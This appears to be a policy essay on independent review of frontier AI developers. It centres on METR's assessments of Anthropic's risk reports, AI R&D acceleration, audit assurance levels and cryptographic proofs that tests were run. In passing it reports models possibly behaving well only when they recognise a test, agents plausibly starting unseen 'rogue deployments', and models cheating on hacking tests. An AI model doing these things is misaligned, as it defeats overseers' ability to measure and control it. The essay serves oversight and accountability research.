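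METR agreed that the risk was very low. It disagreed with parts of the argument, mainly because the model might pursue bad goals without writing about them, or behave well in tests because it recognised that it was being tested. An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant and 17 minor issues. The final version listed three and nine, after Anthropic fixed many of the original problems and METR added some new ones. METR couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation had gone into the new model. It thought the redactions were small and reasonable, and Anthropic told readers more about them at METR's suggestion.

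In March 2026, METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. It saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. It again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. Its main doubt was whether Anthropic's alignment assessment was sensitive enough, because the assessment had missed some minor misbehaviour that METR knew about.

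METR added that it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This is sensible evidence to use, but it isn't available before a model is released.

Anthropic revised the report while METR was reviewing it, so METR published separate reviews of the original and revised versions and advised readers to use the review of the original. This is good practice because a developer could otherwise make its first attempt look better than it was by correcting the report before the review comes out.

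### A survey of 16 employees

The next review, in May 2026, concerned the risk that AI would automate research. Anthropic had argued in its February report that Opus 4.6 couldn't easily replace the company's entry-level researchers. Most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees and reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold.

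METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains how Anthropic arrived at that zero. Five of the 16 first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had misunderstood the threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One never directly answered the question again, but Anthropic still counted that person as a no.

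METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five employees, although it saw only summaries of the conversations. But only employees who had ticked a worrying answer got a message, so the procedure couldn't correct a reassuring answer ticked by mistake.

The wording was a bigger problem. The lowest probability employees could choose was "unlikely", defined as under 50%. Sixteen employees who each saw a 40% chance would have given the same result as 16 who each saw a 1% chance. Employees also learned from the survey that it was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached the threshold, and part of its wording referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR recommended neutral wording, more respondents and an option for very low probabilities.

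METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but said the evidence in the report was inadequate to support it. METR relied instead on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. A regulator who asked only whether METR agreed with Anthropic would have missed most of what METR found.

METR again wrote two versions of its review. It listed the miscounted answer as a significant issue in the original, but dropped it from the updated version because METR expected Anthropic to correct the text. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but didn't, and it made no redactions.

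METR also objected that Anthropic had considered only full automation, even though AI could speed up research dramatically while people still set its direction. The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for automated research. It's unclear whether METR's objection led to the change.

### Eleven weeks of access

Anthropic's threshold is now the point at which AI doubles the pace of its research progress. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI), the company plans to have much stronger protection against theft, and to monitor all of its AI development, by the time it reaches that point. Anthropic wrote in its August report, which covered the period to 15 July, that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two.

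METR studied this claim from mid-August to late October 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's description of its access to Anthropic. Anthropic supplied test scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, staff surveys, and records of its spending on running AI agents. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff and met frequently with two Anthropic researchers. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

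METR concluded that, as of October, Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate covered well-specified tasks, such as programming problems with easily checked answers. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with the research. It found no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next year, but warned that it could have missed one.

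| Estimate | Speed-up | Range |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 | 1.3 to 3 |
| Growth in test scores since October 2025 | 1.9 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| METR's calculation from Anthropic's private numbers, when checking the August claim | 1.97 | Not given |
| Philosopher Toby Ord's reading of the test scores | 1.4 | Not given |

Employees gave a much higher figure for their own work. Those using the most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. These answers came partly from informal polls, and METR found such answers hard to interpret. Even if they were accurate, research may not speed up 12-fold, because researchers who write code faster may still have to wait for experiments to finish.

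### Just under a factor of two

A speed-up of 1.97 is less than a factor of two, so on that calculation Anthropic's August statement was literally true. At that rate, a year of work brings 719 days of progress at the old pace, which is only 11 days short of two years, and the uncertainty is much larger than that gap. As with Grok 4.1's dishonesty rate, the figure was too close to the threshold for anyone to be confident which side the true value was on.

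METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR said the August report understated the acceleration and thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Ord objects that one of the models, Mythos, came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and a larger run usually brings a one-off jump in ability. After adjusting for that jump, the scores show progress only 1.4 times as fast. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the scores were just the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic hadn't redacted, not its main evidence. METR has said that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously.

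Outsiders can't settle this disagreement because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the roughly 100-page report METR sent it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's reason, which was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and to say whether its findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

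Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster, worsening the risks that worried METR. His argument is reasonable, but it would justify removing almost any detailed evidence about the speed-up, including evidence that weakened METR's case.

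METR's access was also limited because the scores for unreleased models were Anthropic's own. METR could recalculate the growth in test scores with different statistical methods, different sets of tests and some models left out, and nearly every version gave about the same answer. This is good protection against a flattering choice of method, but it wouldn't reveal a mistake in how Anthropic ran the tests.

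Five days after METR published, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold and was still evaluating the implications. The threshold applies if the speed-up is either observed or expected. Anthropic relied on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones, so it could accept that it had met the threshold without conceding that its August report was wrong.

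### What voluntary review can and can't do

The case shows that a reviewer working at a company's invitation can reach and publish an unwelcome conclusion. Anthropic invited METR, gave it data that no law required the company to share, and let METR report that Anthropic might already have crossed its own threshold. METR's staff hadn't expected a substantial speed-up, so they probably weren't just looking for evidence of one.

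It's harder to say whether METR caused Anthropic's announcement. The company was preparing to sell shares, and misleading statements to investors can lead to lawsuits. On the day METR published, McCandlish also said that Anthropic would soon report where it stood against its policy. METR's findings may have affected the timing or the wording, but Anthropic might have announced the same thing without them.

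The incentives around this figure were also unusual. Fast progress attracts investors, but crossing a safety threshold creates work and awkward questions. A company that wanted to impress investors and reassure regulators might prefer a figure just below the threshold. There is no evidence that Anthropic aimed for such a figure, but the incentive is a good reason to have someone outside the company calculate it.

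Voluntary review is weakest where a developer has something to hide, because that developer needn't invite anyone. The terms can also change from one review to the next. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and had only the internal report to work from. Anthropic could again veto or redact the review and again did neither, but a veto can make a reviewer more cautious even if the company never uses it.

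A reviewer also can't easily find a fault that the developer has missed. A blog post on the August report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed 11-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous requests. A reviewer who reads only the argument for a safeguard has to assume that the safeguard was switched on.

Reviews can also arrive late. METR's May review covered no model more capable than Opus 4.6, so it didn't apply to the newer Claude Mythos Preview. METR's November review covered models from July, but Anthropic finished training two more internal models between August and October.

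### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

The developer normally makes the decisions about outside reviews. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of a risk report, but it hadn't done so when the August report came out, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and doesn't accept payment from AI companies. It raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. However, developers give it access to their models and let it use them for free, and it relies on this for evaluations, research and engineering.

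This removes the fee that made Gujarat's auditors lenient, but METR still needs the companies' permission to do much of its work, and a harsh review could reduce its access next time. So far that doesn't seem to have happened with Anthropic, which gave METR far more access in the autumn than in May, when METR had criticised the survey. But one developer's behaviour isn't much evidence of how the others would respond.

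Reviewing several companies at once makes it more awkward for any one of them to refuse. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR concluded that AI agents inside such companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people knowing.

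The EU has begun to set conditions for evaluators through its code of practice, which expects developers of the most capable models to use qualified, independent external evaluators unless an exemption applies. Evaluators must have expertise in the risk, technical skill in testing models and good information security, and they must agree to protect trade secrets. They are independent if they don't depend on the developer for money or management and the developer doesn't control their conclusions. A developer's general right to veto a review is hard to reconcile with that definition.

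The code also lets a developer go ahead without an external evaluator if it has searched early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty. This rule is practical while there are so few qualified evaluators, but a developer might find nobody because it offers too little time and poor access. The AI Office could guard against this by asking to see the terms the developer offered.

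The field is small enough for roles to overlap. METR gives technical assistance to the European AI Office and also evaluates several of the companies the Office supervises. That needn't bias METR, but the Office would be wise to have other sources of advice when it judges METR's work.

### A scale for audits

In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and many colleagues proposed a more formal system in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Outside auditors would use confidential information to verify developers' safety and security claims and compare the companies' practices with agreed standards. The audits would cover the company as well as its models, since a good test score doesn't show whether staff could steal a model or ignore a warning.

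The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify.

| Level | What the audit involves |
|---|---|
| 1 | A time-limited audit of particular systems, close to the best current practice |
| 2 | More confidential information, less reliance on the company's word, and a view of the whole organisation |
| 3 | Enough verification to make serious deception by the company hard to sustain |
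| 4 | Continuous verification, strong enough for parties that don't trust each other, such as rival states |

Brundage and colleagues see the first level as a starting point for developers of advanced models, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The top two levels need methods that don't fully exist yet.

The scale would help readers of a system card, because "externally tested" can currently mean a few days with a model or 11 weeks with a company's private data. METR's access in its November assessment seems close to the second level. But the assessment covered one question at one company, and METR still had to trust Anthropic's scores.

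An audit's level describes how thorough the audit was, not how safe the company is. A developer could pass a demanding audit of a modest claim, such as having followed a vague safety framework. If regulators rewarded high levels, developers would have a reason to narrow their claims until a high level was easy to reach. The agreed standards are meant to prevent this, so it matters who writes them.

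### Proving that a test was run

Computer scientists have proposed ways to show that a developer ran a test on the model it names, without making the model public. Most start with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file. Changing even one number in a model changes its fingerprint, and nobody can practically build a different model with the same fingerprint.

*Attestable Audits* (2025), by Schnabl and colleagues, describes a way to test models on secure hardware, which keeps part of a computer closed even to its owner. The developer loads the model's weights into this area and the evaluator loads the questions, so neither sees what the other loaded. The hardware records fingerprints of the model, the questions and the testing program, runs the test, and signs the score together with the fingerprints. A regulator can check the signature with the chip maker's public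 key.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South et al., 2024) describes a method in which the developer publishes a score with a mathematical proof that a model with a given fingerprint produced it. Anyone can check the proof without learning the model's weights or trusting a chip maker. Producing the proof, however, takes far more computation than running the model, so the method is currently impractical for long tests of the largest models. Secure hardware is much faster, but researchers have repeatedly found ways to break into it.

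Either method would make it very hard to invent a score and could also expose some honest mistakes. If xAI had published a fingerprint of the requests it ran, anyone with the complete six-language set could have seen that the fingerprint didn't match.

The developer must also prove that customers get the model that was tested. The fingerprint would have to cover the standing instructions, tools and filters as well as the weights, because one added instruction can change a score as much as it did for Grok 4 Fast. The servers that answer customers would then have to produce matching fingerprints.

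These methods don't by themselves stop developers from reporting selectively. A developer could test ten versions, get a valid signature for each and publish only the best result. To prevent this, the evaluator would have to keep a public log of every run, or release the secret questions only after the developer had committed to a single version.

A proof also can't show that the test was any good. xAI could have proved Grok 4.5's score on MASK-Rectified without showing how many lies the new grading had excluded. A result can also carry a valid signature when a hacking test allowed only one attempt and provided poor tools, or when the model cheated. All five models in the AI Security Institute's July 2026 study tried to cheat. So proofs can replace much of the work of rerunning a test, but people still have to review the argument and design new tests.

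### Cost, secrets and security

Developers' objections to outside checks mostly concern cost, trade secrets and security.

The METR assessment took 11 weeks and required a lot of time from two of the Anthropic researchers who knew the subject best. A large developer can spare that staff time, but a small one might not be able to, and a company that releases a model every month or two can't wait 11 weeks for each. One option is to check the company's methods thoroughly once or twice a year and give each new model a shorter test. Another is to require full audits only of the largest developers, just as the main duties in California's SB 53 apply only to them.

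The objection about trade secrets is strongest against publication. METR agreed in 2025 that the details Anthropic wanted to remove could plausibly have helped Anthropic's competitors. But a company can show a regulator information that it keeps from its rivals. The AI Office already receives unredacted model reports, and Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress should subpoena Anthropic for the full METR assessment. A second evaluator, bound by the same confidentiality, could also check METR's reasoning, which would help the public without revealing anything to competitors.

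Security is a problem because every organisation with access gives attackers another target. METR had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed its systems. METR believes they didn't reach any sensitive information.

Evaluators can reduce the danger of leaks by working on the developer's own computers and limiting who sees the material, as METR did in 2025 when only a small team could read Anthropic's draft. Secure hardware would help too, since an evaluator can't leak weights it never receives. However, the developer may be able to watch tests run on its own computers and learn the questions. The European Commission can have the logging switched off for its own tests, but a private evaluator has to negotiate for the same protection.
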